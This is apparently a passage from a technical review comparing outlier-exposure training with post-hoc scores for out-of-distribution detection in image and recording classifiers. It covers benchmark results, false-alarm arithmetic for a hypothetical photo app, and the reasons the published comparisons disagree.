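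A score that works well after one kind of training can fail after another. ReAct caps unusually large activations inside the network before the detector computes its score. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the largest-logit score lowered average AUROC from 94.4% to 93.3% after training without outliers, but from 98.6% to 86.9% after outlier exposure. Comparing the two kinds of training using a score tuned for training without outliers could therefore understate the benefit of exposure.

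Wang and colleagues also propose a single measure of classification and detection. It is the number of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly, plus the number of flagged shifted images that it would have mislabelled, divided by the number of test images. If a detector accepts 700 of 1,000 images, 630 of them correctly labelled, and flags 300, of which 180 are shifted images that would have been mislabelled, the measure is 81%. Averaged over all thresholds, it was 66.1% for the softmax score without outliers and 62.3% after exposure with YFCC15M. That average includes thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags nearly everything, so a builder would do better to calculate the measure at the threshold the app will use.

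### Shared benchmarks for both families

*OpenOOD* responds to this sort of incompatibility. It notes that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and that researchers prepared images differently even for the same benchmark. It implements 35 methods in one codebase, including outlier exposure and UDG, the clustering method for unlabelled pools. It distinguishes near outliers, which differ from the in-distribution data only in their classes, from far outliers, which also differ visibly in style.

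They concluded that extra outlier data "seems not necessary or requires further exploration", that simple ways of altering training images gave the best results, and that post-hoc scores were generally no worse than methods that change the training. Because the comparison ranks whole methods, a good post-hoc score on one network can beat training with outliers on another, even if training with outliers would also improve the first network. The results do show that a builder should try simple image alterations and post-hoc scores before collecting outliers.

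Results vary more on the later *OpenOOD v1.5* test sets. In the replication by Wan and colleagues, exposure clearly helped with near outliers for CIFAR-10 but hardly helped with far outliers for a subset of ImageNet.

Lunardi and colleagues provide a newer test in a field with few standard benchmarks. Their own detector, HyperTF, uses both the original recording and its frequency spectrum to train feature vectors of length 1, with each class pointing in its own direction. If proxy outliers are available, another loss term separates their features from those of the in-distribution data. HyperTF scores inputs by the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. The table gives the share of outliers missed, and the last column adds MixOE, which blends in-distribution data with outliers.

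| Recordings | Test outliers | No outliers | Proxy outliers | Proxy outliers and MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Near | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| One channel | Far | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| Several channels | Near | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| Several channels | Far | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

When near and far outliers were separated, training with proxy outliers helped by at most 1.2 points and made one result worse. Detection of far outliers with several channels improved slightly for each of the five largest recording types, but the miss rate for the remaining types rose from 1.32% to 5.55%. The training outliers for this test came only from near datasets, which are fewer and less varied. Training with proxies also lowered the classification score, which matters for the comparison because the detection gains were so small.

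Standard outlier exposure with the softmax score did worse. It missed 72.6% of near outliers in single-channel recordings and 76.1% in multi-channel recordings, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for ordinary classifiers. The failure may come from the score rather than the outliers. When Lunardi and colleagues tested HyperTF networks trained with proxies on multi-channel recordings, the softmax score missed 84.6% of near outliers and the normalised Mahalanobis score missed 4.9%, so a builder who tried only softmax would have rejected a good detector. However, HyperTF with the softmax score is not a fair substitute for outlier exposure, because HyperTF never trains its class probabilities to be uncertain on outliers.

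### From error rates to daily alarms

A detector can still raise many false alarms after a large improvement in FPR95, the share of normal images it wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. Suppose the photo app receives 10,000 images a day, 1% of them outliers, and its detector has the average CIFAR-10 FPR95 from the 2018 experiments. That average was 34.9% for the plain classifier and 9.5% after exposure to example outliers.

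The app receives 100 outliers and 9,900 ordinary photographs. Either detector catches 95 of the outliers. The plain classifier also flags

$$9{,}900\times0.349\approx3{,}455$$

ordinary photographs, and the exposed one flags 9,900 × 0.095 ≈ 940. The share of flags that are correct rises from 95/3,550 = 2.7% to 95/1,035 = 9.2%.

If a reviewer needs ten seconds per image, exposure cuts the time spent checking flags to about three hours a day instead of ten hours. Even with exposure, more than nine flags in ten are false. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 95/9,900, or just under 1%. If the outliers all resembled CIFAR-100, where the 2018 false-alarm rate after exposure was 28.0%, the detector would raise 2,772 false alarms and only 3.3% of its flags would be correct.

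The published precision figures look much better because the tests contain more outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five in-distribution images. With that mixture, the same detector, which catches 95 of 100 outliers and has a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, also flags 47.5 of 500 in-distribution images, so two-thirds of its flags are correct.

The calculation also assumes a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, which the builder cannot set without examples of those outliers. The builder can instead use in-distribution data to choose a threshold with a known false alarm rate. If the app flags 5% of ordinary photographs, it raises 495 false alarms a day with any detector. The number of outliers it catches can then be worked out from the results of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

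| Test outliers | Training | Outliers caught, of 100 | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over seven sets | Plain | 47 | 495 | 8.7% |
| Average over seven sets | Exposure | 85 | 495 | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100 only | Plain | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 only | Exposure | 46 | 495 | 8.5% |

With exposure, the detector now finds more outliers for almost the same amount of review. If the app's outliers are mostly near ones, it finds about six more a day.

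### Why the comparisons disagree

In all the CIFAR-10 studies, exposure greatly improves the detection of far outliers. The results for near outliers, shown in the next table, vary more. "False alarms" and "missed outliers" are the two versions of FPR95, so only the direction of change is comparable between them.

| Comparison | In-distribution data | Proxy outliers | Test outliers | Measure | Without | With |
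|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | False alarms | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | CIFAR-100 | Missed outliers | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | False alarms | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | CIFAR-10 | Missed outliers | 80.6% | 84.6% |
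| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | Places | Hard unseen classes | AUROC | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | YFCC15M | Hard unseen classes | AUROC | 75.1% | 72.6% |

With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, the 2018 and 2022 results are in opposite directions, but the disagreement is probably minor. In 2018, AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and precision measured over all thresholds fell. Exposure had almost no effect, and a different threshold or network could easily turn a small gain into a small loss.

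The results differ more on CIFAR-10, where exposure removed about a third of the false alarms in 2018 but only a tenth of the misses in 2022. The proxy data are a likely reason, because 80 Million Tiny Images, unlike OpenImages, shares its processing with CIFAR-10. The studies also differ in how they trained the exposed network and which error they measured, so testing this explanation would require changing only the proxy collection.

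The source of the proxies may also explain why the large-scale results differ. Wang and colleagues found losses from exposure, but in 2018 it reduced false alarms for a Tiny ImageNet classifier from 67.3% to 11.6% on unseen ImageNet classes. The proxies in the 2018 experiment came from the full ImageNet collection, as did the test outliers. For the scene classifier, whose proxies mostly showed objects, exposure reduced false alarms on ImageNet pictures from 86.3% to 65.3% but did not help with unseen scenes. Even when the proxy collection had thousands of classes, the benefit depended on whether the proxies differed from the training data in the same way as the test outliers.

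Suitable proxy outliers are easier to find when the in-distribution data are narrow. Shah's apple-leaf classifier improved greatly with 1,600 general pictures, because it could learn a useful difference from almost any picture without an apple leaf. Such easy differences are much rarer when the task is to detect unseen bird species. On that task, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues found almost no change from ordinary outlier exposure, while Wang and colleagues found losses of 5 to 13 points. Both results count against using general photographs to detect new species, although the size of the harm seems to depend on the training.

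Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Outlier exposure nearly always looks strong beside the plain softmax score, which is often a weak detector. But in Shen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, standard exposure missed 61.94% of outliers, while the best detector that used no training outliers missed 48.60%. A fair comparison uses each family's best detection score, puts the same effort into tuning both, and keeps the test outliers out of training and tuning.
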